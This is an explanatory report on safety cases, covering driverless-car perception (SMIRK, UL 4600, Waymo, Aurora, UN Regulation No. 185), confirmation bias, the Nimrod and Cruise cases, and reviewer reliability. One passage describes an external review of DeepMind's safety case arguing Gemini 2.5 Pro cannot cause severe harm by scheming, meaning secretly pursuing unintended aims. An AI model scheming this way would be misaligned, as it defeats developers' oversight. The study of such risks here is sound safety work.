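Evidence can agree with a claim and still be nearly worthless, if it would probably have looked the same had the claim been false. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend considering both possibilities. One measure they describe is

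[P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c)]

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence e if the claim c is true, and P(e | ¬c) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The result is near 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim.

Suppose an adequate detector would pass a test on new images 95 per cent of the time, and an inadequate one 10 per cent of the time. A pass then scores 0.81. If the developers test on their own training images, almost any detector will pass. If the probabilities are then 99 and 90 per cent, a pass scores only 0.05. Bloomfield and Rushby would not calculate the numbers in most cases, because an assessor can ask informally how much more likely an adequate detector is to pass than an inadequate one.

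### Recording and answering doubts

A defeater is a stated reason why a claim could be false or its evidence insufficient. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe the opposite of a claim, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. If the detector misses 12 per cent of pedestrians in a track test, this rebuts the claim that it misses at most 7 per cent. If the developers saw the verification images, the claim may still be true, but the test no longer supports it.

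*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes how a software tool can handle defeaters, which are doubts about a safety case. A reviewer can attach a doubt to any part of the case, even a doubt as vague as "I think there's something missing here". Until someone resolves it, the tool treats that part and every claim that depends on it as unsupported, and the developer cannot close the case.

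The table gives three invented doubts about the pedestrian detector.

| Doubt | Finding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The verification images contain no wheelchair users | In new films, the detector misses 15 per cent of them | Confirmed: the team retrains the detector and repeats the tests |
| The developers had access to the verification images | Server records show no access | Refuted: the doubt and the answer stay on file |
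| Reflections of people in shop windows could trigger braking | This happened once in a million kilometres | Accepted as a residual risk |

A refuted doubt stays on file because a later assessor may have the same one. The assessor can also challenge the answer, for instance by asking whether the server records are complete. That challenge then becomes a defeater with its own investigation.

The method records doubts but does not ensure that anyone thinks of the important ones. A developer could list twenty easy doubts, refute them all and appear thorough. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about such confidence-inflating defeaters. It recommends recording why each defeater is in the case, what assumptions lie behind it and how much it could weaken the argument. Reviewers need these details most when the developer has dismissed a defeater.

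### Why multiplying probabilities misleads

Assessors sometimes want to express their confidence in the top claim as a number. An obvious method is to estimate the probability that each supporting claim is true and multiply the results:

confidence in the parent claim = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

Multiplying the confidence in each supporting claim gives the correct confidence in the parent claim if the parent needs every supporting claim to be true and the claims are independent. Twenty claims at 95 per cent then give only 36 per cent. A more cautious method adds up the doubts instead, because the claims may be correlated. Twenty doubts of 5 per cent add up to 100 per cent, which leaves no confidence. By either method, a developer who divides a vague claim into precise parts, each with a little doubt, could get a lower score even though the argument is better.

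Multiplication also gives the wrong figure when supporting claims are meant to reinforce each other. Suppose either track tests or road tests would be enough to show that the detector doesn't fail at dusk, and an assessor has 90 per cent confidence in each. Multiplying gives 81 per cent, so the second set of tests appears to have reduced confidence. The right figure is 99 per cent if the tests' weaknesses are independent, and 90 per cent even if the tests always mislead together.

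Bloomfield and Rushby once used both multiplication and the sum of doubts to calculate confidence, but in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) they no longer recommend either for general use. They now choose the calculation according to how the supporting claims relate, for example whether the claims cover different circumstances or address the same concern in different ways. They calculate confidence only after checking the argument's logic and answering the defeaters.

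Other researchers distrust such numbers altogether because they look more precise than the judgments behind them. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves cite the Challenger space shuttle, whose managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious concerns about its seals in cold weather. Words can mislead too. Officials understood "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that absolute figures from the earlier method mean little and are useful only for comparison. It also describes interviews with 19 practitioners, only one of whom favoured quantitative methods.

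A simpler option is to count defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 18|20 means the developer has resolved 18 of 20 known defeaters. The count is easy to check, but the remaining two could be trivial or could invalidate the safety case. A list of the open doubts and accepted risks would be more useful to a regulator than either kind of number.

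### SMIRK's published case

SMIRK is an example of a completed safety argument. Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS and published the argument along with the requirements, code, images and test results. Engineers from one company led the network's training, and engineers from another led its verification. The table compares the main requirements with the results on the verification images, first for the network alone and then for the network with the run-time monitor, which rejects unfamiliar input.

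| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.2% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Groups of five successive images with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.1% | 2.3% |

The network alone produced too many false detections, so SMIRK needs the monitor. But the monitor also rejected real pedestrians, which raised the number of misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927.

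Borg and colleagues conclude that the component meets all its requirements, but the last row of the table contradicts this. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1 per cent of the groups, whereas the team compared the results with a limit of 3 per cent. By the written limit, the component fails when the monitor is on. An outsider can find this rebutting defeater because the limit and the result are both public.

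The results for different kinds of pedestrian raise another doubt. Each of the first three groups below consists of a single simulated figure, and the percentages cover all distances.

| Group | Missed by network alone | Missed with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Man (a construction worker) | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| Woman (in business clothes) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Child | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Anyone touching the edge of the picture | 16.0% | 21.9% |

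Borg and colleagues considered children the most troublesome group and checked them separately. Most of the children SMIRK missed were more than 80 metres away, beyond the range in the requirements. Within 50 metres, it missed 0.8 per cent of children.

The construction worker is the greater concern. Nearly all the pedestrian images that the monitor wrongly rejected were of him, and he was within 50 metres in all of them. The published counts imply that SMIRK missed him in about 9 per cent of the images at that range, which is over the 7 per cent limit. The overall rate is only 3.2 per cent because the other two figures were rarely missed. SMIRK probably missed him more often because he looks unlike the three adults in the training images.

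Performance was even worse for people at the edge of the picture. The team recorded this weakness in its log of known errors, which AMLAS requires so that engineers can design the rest of the car to handle those errors.

In the full simulation, the team ran 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 combinations to include every pair of values. SMIRK braked in all of them and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started 15 or 20 metres ahead, too close for the car to stop. SMIRK also passed 25 repeats with slightly altered values, and it never braked for an object that was not a pedestrian. Even if the scenarios were random and independent, 50 successes in a row would rule out only failure rates above about 6 per cent, so they are not enough to show that braking fails in fewer than 1 per cent of approaches.

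The case leaves much unproved even for country roads in clear daylight. The tests for ghost braking used only plain shapes such as cones and cubes, not deer, road signs or posters. All pedestrians had the same radar signature, which may have made them easier to tell apart from the shapes. The monitor was unreliable at close range, so the team switched it off for objects within 10 metres. The requirements cover only upright people, which excludes someone who has fallen in the road. Borg and colleagues warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

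### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard, first published in 2020, for vehicles that can drive themselves. It would cover a pedestrian detector in a driverless taxi, but not a system like SMIRK, which only assists a driver. The developer must produce a safety case for the whole vehicle. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the developer must also define what "safe" means and argue that the vehicle meets that definition.

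The standard relies on long lists of topics to consider, including unusual conditions in the operating domain. It has no pass or fail criteria for safety, as *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (2024) notes. It also strongly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards. Suppose a company will tolerate ten serious injuries per billion kilometres and finds 30 hazards, each expected to cause 0.5 over that distance. Each hazard looks minor, but together they are expected to cause 15 serious injuries, which is more than the company will tolerate.

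According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), the draft put to a vote requires the developer to support the claim of acceptable perception performance with at least the false negative and false positive rates. Other measures are optional. A developer could therefore report an overall miss rate like SMIRK's without a separate result for construction workers, unless an assessor asked for results by group.

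The lists make known problems harder to overlook. But two companies can follow the standard with different definitions of "safe", and a regulator would still have to decide whether either is good enough.

### What Waymo and Aurora have published

Waymo has published more about its methods than about its complete argument. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains how the company decides whether its cars are ready for the road. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) gives an acceptance criterion. In simulated and staged conflicts, Waymo's software must do at least as well as a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver. Waymo applies this test separately to groups of scenarios and kinds of road user, so good results with cars cannot make up for poor results with pedestrians.

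*Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) summarises Waymo's later work. Waymo links each hazard to acceptance criteria and measurable indicators. It treats the results as predictions until the cars are in service. It also reviews whether the criteria are reasonable and whether the argument and evidence are credible, a step it calls a Case Credibility Assessment.

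Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, published the framework of its safety case in 2021. The top claim is that Aurora's vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. The framework divides this into claims that the vehicles are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy, and divides each of those into more detailed claims. In April 2025 Aurora announced that it had completed the safety case for its first driverless route, between Dallas and Houston.

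Outsiders can check Aurora's framework for missing claims, but it does not include the evidence. They can judge Waymo's criteria from its papers, but these do not contain the full argument for any version of its software. Readers therefore cannot compare each limit with the matching result, the comparison that revealed the problems in SMIRK's case. Waymo's crash data partly make up for this, but they became available only after the cars were on the road.

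Companies have commercial and legal reasons to keep test results private. SMIRK's industrial partners were so wary of liability that Borg and colleagues removed most records of who had contributed what, even though the system runs only in a simulator.

### Cases for systems that keep changing

Researchers have recently tried to adapt safety cases to AI systems that change after approval. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that traditional cases assume a precise specification, known kinds of failure and a fixed design. Developers of large AI models often discover what a model can do only after training it. They may have no correct answers to test it against, and an outside supplier may change the model without notice.

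Lee and colleagues classify the claims, arguments and evidence used in these safety cases, and provide templates for common situations. For example, if nobody knows the correct answers, the developer can argue that the new system is no riskier than the people or software it replaces. A pedestrian detector rarely has this problem because testers can usually tell whether a person was in the road. Comparison is still useful for setting the detector's acceptance criterion, as Waymo does with its model of a human driver.

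Lee and colleagues' template for updates is more relevant to cars. They propose software that links each claim to current test results and operating data, so that a change in the system also updates the case. If a carmaker retrained its detector, the software could mark every result from the old network as out of date but keep the evidence about the camera's position. It could not determine how many tests the new network needs, and engineers have no agreed method for that either. They tried the approach on a system that helps a government evaluate tenders, not on one where a wrong claim could kill someone.

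## Whether safety cases make systems safer

In Britain, new systems in defence, nuclear power and the railways need a safety case before they can enter service. Researchers have very little evidence that this requirement prevents accidents. Some critics think safety cases can make a system more dangerous, because writing one may convince engineers that the system is safe when it is not.

### Looking for evidence of safety

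Nancy Leveson, the best-known critic of safety cases, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that engineers who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and interpret doubtful results in its favour, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. They would look for different evidence if they set out to show that the system was dangerous. According to Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, research has shown that producing a safety case without this bias is extremely difficult and may be impossible.

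The bias can weaken good evidence even if everyone is honest. In the earlier example, an adequate detector passed a test 95 per cent of the time and an inadequate one 10 per cent, so a pass scored 0.81 as evidence. Suppose the team runs the test on ten sets of images, finds a plausible excuse for each failure, such as a dirty lens, and cites a pass in the safety case. If the tests are independent, the chance that an inadequate detector passes at least one is

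1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

An adequate detector almost always passes at least one test, so the score falls to about 0.21. A reader who sees only the cited test will still think it is strong evidence.

Leveson has also suggested that a safety case draws the regulator into its authors' way of thinking, when the regulator should act as their adversary. Ladkin (2014), in the mailing-list debate *The Next Accident Awaits*, asked why civil aircraft assessors do not suffer badly from the same confirmation bias. Another message, in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, adds that some companies present the same arguments for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities and to safety case assessors, who seem to work in much the same way. Leveson (2014) replied that Ladkin was using a narrower definition of confirmation bias than psychologists do. Neither side had measured the bias. If civil aviation assessors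 have it, the bias is a problem for prescribed processes as well as for safety cases.

One remedy, which *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends, is to appoint challengers from inside and outside the company whose explicit goal is to find flaws in the safety case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, tried this on a published case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose AI model. Google DeepMind had argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to do this, and tests suggested that Gemini fell short.

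DeepMind's argument assumed that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers found two software accidents that contradict this. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and lost over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In both cases, ordinary controls failed to stop a single bad change that no one had tried to hide.

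The reviewers also judged that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini performed poorly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use. The exercise shows that outsiders can find a weak assumption that the authors accepted. However, reviewers who set out to find faults have their own bias, and the study did not compare them with neutral reviewers. The reviewers also held the case to the standards for a product release decision, although DeepMind may have written it only as research.

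A more radical proposal is to replace the safety case with a risk case, in which the developer describes how the system could cause harm. In 2009 Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer who had investigated the loss of a military aircraft, recommended that the British armed forces rename their safety cases "risk cases". According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence reviewed risk cases and rejected them. The rejection does not prove that risk cases would fail, but they have a weakness. A short list of risks may mean either that the system is safe or that nobody looked hard for risks, and a regulator would still need an argument to tell which.

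### The Nimrod safety case

Haddon-Cave investigated the loss of a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and ignited on a very hot air duct, which ran through a part of the aircraft where fuel could collect and the crew had no means of putting out a fire.

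BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. They could have found the danger but did not. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes Haddon-Cave's verdict that the case was "riddled with errors" and "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE left more than 40 per cent of the hazards open and more than 30 per cent unclassified, but gave the ministry the impression that it had finished the work. QinetiQ supported the case without checking it properly.

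Engineers now call this kind of failure paper safety. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes a culture in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and do little to make it so. It adds that the accident report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the crash. This overstates the link, because the design flaws were decades older than the safety case, and years of ordinary airworthiness checks had missed them too. The people who wrote the safety case also missed the flaws, and it gave everyone else a reason to stop looking for them.

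The team also departed from the method by writing the case long after the aircraft entered service. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, rejects the criticism that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development, since the method calls for starting with the design. But regulators often deal with products already in use. If a regulator asked for a safety case for a pedestrian detector that had been on sale for five years, the carmaker might rely on its record of few reported crashes, which leaves out every miss that a driver corrected. The Nimrod team was similarly reassured by the aircraft's 30 years of flying.

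### Weak evidence of benefit

Habli and colleagues reviewed the research in 2020 and concluded that the evidence for the value of safety cases is weak. This conclusion is notable because they work at the University of York, where researchers developed both AMLAS and Goal Structuring Notation.

The main study Habli and colleagues found was a 2017 NASA report by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, who read the literature, interviewed practitioners and collected seven claims about safety cases, for example that they are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone and organise information better. Habli and colleagues consider these claims too broad to test. Practitioners also reported benefits in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), but people who have built their careers on a method are likely to think well of it. Habli and colleagues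 describe published accounts of large projects that used safety cases successfully as little more than detailed anecdotes.

In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway explain why an industry's low accident rate, which supporters of a safety method often cite, is poor evidence for any software safety standard, whether it requires a safety case or prescribes a process. Careful developers may follow the standard and also build safe systems, without the standard making any difference. Some assessors are more lenient than others, and companies may have used several versions of the standard. A standard that worked well for older systems may also fail for more complex or autonomous ones.

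Comparing accident rates across industries does not show whether safety cases make systems safer, because the industries differ in too many other ways. For example, British nuclear plants need safety cases and airliner software generally does not, but any gap between their accident rates could come from the many other differences between reactors and airliners.

Serious accidents are also too rare for a quick comparison. Suppose two groups of companies differ only in that one writes safety cases, which halves its accident rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers would need to observe both groups for long enough to expect about 46 accidents in the group without safety cases and 23 in the other. If the group without safety cases averaged one accident every two years, this would take about 90 years.

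Researchers could get results sooner by measuring an earlier effect. Graydon and Holloway list several ways a standard might work, including making developers more competent and giving certifiers the power to insist on a safer design. Habli and colleagues suggest measuring how well engineers understand the contribution of software failures to hazards. Their proposed study would compare three ways of justifying aircraft software: a safety case, a log showing that the risk from every hazard is low or tolerable, and the documents that DO-178C requires.

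They think that a more rigorous argument might make very little difference for ordinary wheel-braking software, but might reduce incidents for software that taxis an aircraft without a pilot. Engineers know less about how the taxiing software could fail, so they may learn more from writing the argument. If this is right, a safety case should help more with a pedestrian detector than with conventional brakes. A proper test would require paying for the same safety work more than once, which companies are unlikely to approve.

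Process standards such as DO-178C are an alternative to safety cases, but Graydon and Holloway found little compelling evidence that they work either. Habli and colleagues want researchers to compare safety cases with rival methods, because the money a company spends on a safety case could pay for other safety work, such as more track tests.

### How well reviewers find flaws

Even a carefully written safety case offers little protection if nobody notices its mistakes. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues examined how often such mistakes occur in three real safety cases in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006). Two of them independently read the cases and marked every step where they thought the reasoning was faulty, then discussed their marks and agreed which were justified.

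One safety case supported a plan to let aircraft in Europe fly with less vertical distance between them, another concerned European air traffic control as a whole, and the third argued that a layer of clay in Switzerland could hold radioactive waste safely for ten million years. The reviewers read only the diagrams of the argument for the two air traffic cases.

| Safety case | Pages read | Marked by reviewer A | Marked by reviewer B | Different fallacies | Found by both |
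|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical distance between aircraft | 9 | 15 | 18 | 29 | 4 |
| European air traffic control | 2 | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 |
| Radioactive waste | 22 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The reviewers later agreed that one of the three steps A had marked in the waste case was sound. Both thought the waste case was the most convincing of the three cases.

The most common mistake in the safety case on vertical distance was to cite evidence that did not support the claim. For example, the authors gave four reasons to believe that the design of the pilots' training was valid, but three of those reasons stated only that someone had specified parts of the training. A carmaker would make the same mistake if it claimed that its images were representative because it had written a data collection plan.

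In the air traffic control case, the argument was that the whole airspace would be safe because each region was, but it did not cover the handover of aircraft between regions. Similarly, a detector and a braking system that each work well alone can fail together, for instance if the detector reports a position slightly too late for the brakes.

The two reviewers often disagreed. The count for the case on vertical distance is hard to interpret because the authors of that case repeated one faulty step 15 times, and reviewer A stopped marking it after a few. If each repeated step counts once, A found 12 different problems and B found four, and only one of these was the same. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two samples, and the same formula gives a rough number of problems in the document:

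N ≈ (12 × 4) / 1 = 48

The two reviewers had found 15 problems between them, less than a third of that estimate. The estimate is very uncertain, because a second shared problem would have halved it to 24. The formula also assumes that the reviewers worked independently and that every problem was equally easy to find. But the small overlap suggests that a third reviewer would have found more.

Greenwell and colleagues did not design the study to measure agreement. They judged only the reasoning, and a system can be safe even if the argument for its safety contains fallacies. The reviewers were also not experts in air traffic or radioactive waste, so they might have missed factual mistakes.

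To help reviewers, the team produced a list of 33 common fallacies in eight groups. One is arguing from ignorance, such as claiming that a car has no further hazards because nobody has found any, without showing that anyone searched thoroughly. The team planned controlled trials in which students and professional engineers would look for flawed arguments, some with the list and some without. Such trials can measure how many flaws people miss, which the original study could not do because nobody knew how many flaws there were.

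Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) found that 63 per cent of the practitioners they interviewed used defeaters to gain confidence in a case, and 47 per cent used checklists. A checklist could remind an assessor to compare each limit with its result, the step that exposes the mistake in SMIRK's published case. It is less likely to help an assessor think of a hazard that nobody has listed.

Skilled review also takes a lot of time. Barrett and colleagues needed six people for about one day a week over three months, and completed only one round of criticism. Practitioners in the 2018 study reported a shortage of people with experience of safety cases. A regulator that received a new case each time a carmaker retrained its detector could quickly run out of qualified reviewers.

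### When a company misinforms its regulator

A good reviewer can still reach the wrong conclusion if the company leaves something out. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi, owned by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, braked but ran her over and stopped with her underneath. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and made the taxi pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

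Cruise's staff met California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. They played a video of the crash but did not mention the dragging, which many Cruise employees already knew about. The department said it learned of the dragging from another government agency, and on 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. Lawyers hired by Cruise later concluded that the staff had meant to show the full video but had internet problems, and that they should have told the regulators what happened. In 2024 Cruise admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash.

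A safety case could have helped prevent the Cruise taxi from dragging the person trapped under it. Pulling over after a crash is often the safest response, but not if someone is under the car. A reviewer could have raised this doubt before the taxis entered service, and Cruise would then have had to show that its software could recognise a trapped person or would keep the car still.

A safety case is much less useful against the company's later omission of the dragging, because a regulator who sees only the company's account may have no reason to doubt it. However, a written claim makes some omissions easier to punish. If a company has claimed that its cars will not move while someone could be underneath, it cannot easily argue that a dragging was too unimportant to mention.

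To discover an omission, regulators need information the company does not control, such as police reports, witness statements and direct access to the vehicle's recordings. A fixed test would have revealed this failure only if the regulator had thought to place a dummy under the car.

### Safety cases for general-purpose AI models

People use the same general-purpose AI model to write software, answer medical questions and operate other programs, so its developer cannot describe a fixed operating domain. Clymer and colleagues (2024) and Buhl and colleagues (2024) still recommend that developers write a safety case before release, with its claim limited to a particular setting or way of deploying the model. Both groups cite the use of safety cases in other industries. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety policies.

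A safety case limited to one setting can still leave that setting unclear. DeepMind's safety case for Gemini covered "internal deployment", but Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether this included all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

Feakins and colleagues object that such cases start too late, since developers test a finished model and argue that it is safe because they found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers also test their engines, but they rely on decisions made throughout the design to reduce hazards. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to do the same, for example by considering before training whether the data should include information about weapons, and to keep analyzing hazards until the model is retired.

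The disagreement is partly about emphasis. Clymer and colleagues accept that their framework could also cover decisions about training, and Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss other stages of a model's life. Some abilities emerge only after training, as Lee and colleagues note, and early hazard analysis cannot cover these.

Clymer and colleagues also suggest reviewing a risk case alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues criticise this because safety authorities have rejected risk cases, which were invented to replace safety cases. That history is a weak reason to reject using both together, since the DeepMind review shows that arguing the opposite side can expose mistakes.

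Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, opposes the use of safety cases for these models. He argues that they make developers' reasoning worse, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case brings together evidence about risk from throughout development, so his criticism applies to paper safety. This answers only part of his objection, because a developer that wants to release a model still has a reason to look for evidence in favour of release, however early it starts.

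### Which flaws belong to the method

A flaw lies in the safety case method if it would remain when honest and competent people applied the method properly. By this standard, the main failures in the Nimrod case were faults of practice. BAE left hazards open and QinetiQ approved work it had not checked, neither of which the method required. Starting a safety case only after release is also a fault of practice, although a regulator that asks for nothing before release encourages it.

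Safety cases are inherently prone to confirmation bias because the author's task is to show that the system is safe. Independent challengers can reduce this bias, but only if they are involved from the start and have enough time. Some disagreement between reviewers is also unavoidable, because safety arguments depend on judgment and no program can check whether a list of hazards is complete. Better training and several independent readers would reduce this disagreement but not eliminate it.

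Cruise was to blame for its omissions, but a regulator cannot assume that every company is honest. A safety case gives the company more control over the evidence than a fixed test does, so a regulator that relies on safety cases needs its own access to crash data and test records.

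## How regulators have begun to accept safety cases

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum voted for two sets of rules that require companies to provide a safety case for driverless vehicles. British nuclear sites and hospitals already use safety cases, and Britain is preparing an approval system for driverless cars. The regulator's role varies. A nuclear inspector can refuse permission if the case is weak, whereas a hospital software company approves its own case before giving it to the customer.

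### Two UN rules for driverless vehicles

Governments use the forum, known as WP.29, to agree on technical rules for vehicles. It adopted two texts with the same technical requirements because its members belong to two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to the 1958 treaty, under which an authority approves a design before sale (type approval) and other members recognise that approval. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to the 1998 treaty, which also suits countries such as the United States, where carmakers certify their own vehicles.

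Twelve members, including China, the European Union, Japan, Britain and the United States, voted for the global regulation, and Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to *ADS* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

Regulation No. 185 has not yet been legally adopted. In its notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) described it as a draft and printed its number in square brackets. The regulation will count as adopted and take effect six months after the notice, unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. The likely date is therefore 30 January 2027, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had reported that the rules would enter into force in about a month.

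Both rules cover systems that do all the driving while they are switched on. They would apply to the pedestrian detector in a driverless taxi, but not to emergency braking that only assists a driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), a Japanese representative told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

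### From the audit to in-service reports

The manufacturer first needs a safety management system, meaning standing processes for finding, controlling and reviewing risk. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, the January draft requires this system to cover development, production and use on the road, with regular internal and external audits. An auditor could ask who can stop the fleet if the detector starts missing people on scooters, and how quickly that person would find out. The audit examines the organisation, so a company could pass it and still have a poor detector.

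The safety case must cover the vehicle itself. In it, the manufacturer describes the operating domain, including its geographic limits, road types, weather and lighting, and presents claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The performance requirements are qualitative. For example, the system must detect and respond to objects that matter for driving, must not cause a collision, and must try to reduce the severity of any collision it cannot avoid. Sidley notes that the draft sets no numerical performance limits, so the manufacturer must propose and defend its own limit on missed pedestrians.

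The authority then assesses the case. It can judge whether the test environments were suitable and ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests. The manufacturer must support its claims with simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a late amendment requires the manufacturer to document each simulation tool's scope and limitations. A company that knows its simulator omits reflections on wet roads would have to disclose this, but it could not disclose a limitation it had not noticed.

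Another late amendment to the global regulation clarifies that its detailed provisions for confirmatory track tests apply when an authority conducts or requires them. These tests include too few runs to prove that a vehicle is safe, since the failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent after 20 successful runs. But they can expose a false claim. If a company claims that braking fails in 0.3 per cent of approaches, the chance of two or more failures in 20 independent runs is only about one in 600. An authority that sees two failures has good reason to doubt the claim, or to ask whether the company tested under easier conditions.

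Once the vehicles are on the road, the manufacturer must monitor them, investigate safety-relevant events, report those events to the authority and use what it learns to revise the hazard analysis. The vehicle must also have a data recorder, and the final amendments require it to record images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after. Investigators must be able to retrieve the data in standard formats, and the manufacturer must provide the information needed to interpret the data.

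Crashes are too rare to give early warning, so the European Commission has proposed also tracking signs of danger such as short following distances. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that the Commission tested this idea on recordings of human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Judged by following distance, a randomly chosen crash looked more dangerous than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving 88.3 per cent of the time.

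That score is good, but most warnings would still be false. A threshold might flag 80 per cent of the stretches of driving that end in a crash and 20 per cent of the others. If one stretch in 10,000 ends in a crash, only about one warning in 2,500 would precede a crash. The measure is therefore more useful for spotting a change across a fleet, such as a rise in close following after a software update, than for judging a single event.

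The texts also have gaps. In September 2026 Britain listed some requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no specific provision for assessing them, and some assessment provisions that have no matching requirement. Engineers use traceability to find such gaps in a product. In a regulation, these gaps could lead two authorities to assess the same requirement differently, or one to overlook it.

### The careful human driver

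The rules require an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Whether a system meets this acceptance criterion depends on how the manufacturer represents that driver.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 metres in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared. A driver who takes one second to react hits the pedestrian at about 22 km/h. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds hits the pedestrian at about 42 km/h. An automated car that hits the pedestrian at 30 km/h is therefore worse than the first driver and better than the second. This comparison also depends on whether a careful driver would have slowed down beforehand because of parked cars or children nearby.

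In May 2026 Britain proposed guidance that manufacturers should explain how they define and apply the criterion, taking account of national differences. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) describes two approaches. A manufacturer can compare its system with a model of a driver, as in the example, or it can define the behaviour expected of a careful driver, such as slowing down near a school. An assessor could use the explanation to challenge the manufacturer's choice, but two manufacturers could still satisfy the rule with different standards.

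The wider guidance document covers topics from definitions to the structure of a safety case. It is meant to help authorities interpret the rules consistently without adding obligations. The forum received it in November 2026 and could adopt it in March 2027. If Regulation No. 185 takes effect in January, manufacturers could apply for approval before governments have formally adopted the guidance.

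### What the rules ask of machine learning

The UN rules do not prescribe a technology, so they do not set a maximum miss rate for a pedestrian detector or a minimum number of training images. A company can use a neural network if it can justify the result in its safety case. The six-stage AMLAS argument could form the part of the case about the detector, and the rest would cover path planning, braking and the vehicle's response to failures.

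This flexibility makes the assessor's job harder. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, a proposal that led to the UN working group on AI noted that approval authorities lacked a frame of reference for auditing the development of learned components. The group has since produced a reference document on risks and how to manage them. It covers seven risks that apply throughout a system's life, including poor documentation and traceability, weak governance, and processes that drift from what the company planned. Assessors can use such a list to ask better questions, but they still have to judge whether the answers are good enough.

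In October 2026 Japan pointed out that end-to-end driving models can respond flexibly to traffic and depend less on detailed maps, but that investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure or find its cause. Japan proposed that the group first identify the problems, then discuss whether these models need their own requirements, and only then amend the rules. Until that happens, a manufacturer can argue from the behaviour of the whole vehicle, but may struggle to explain how it knows it has corrected a fault.

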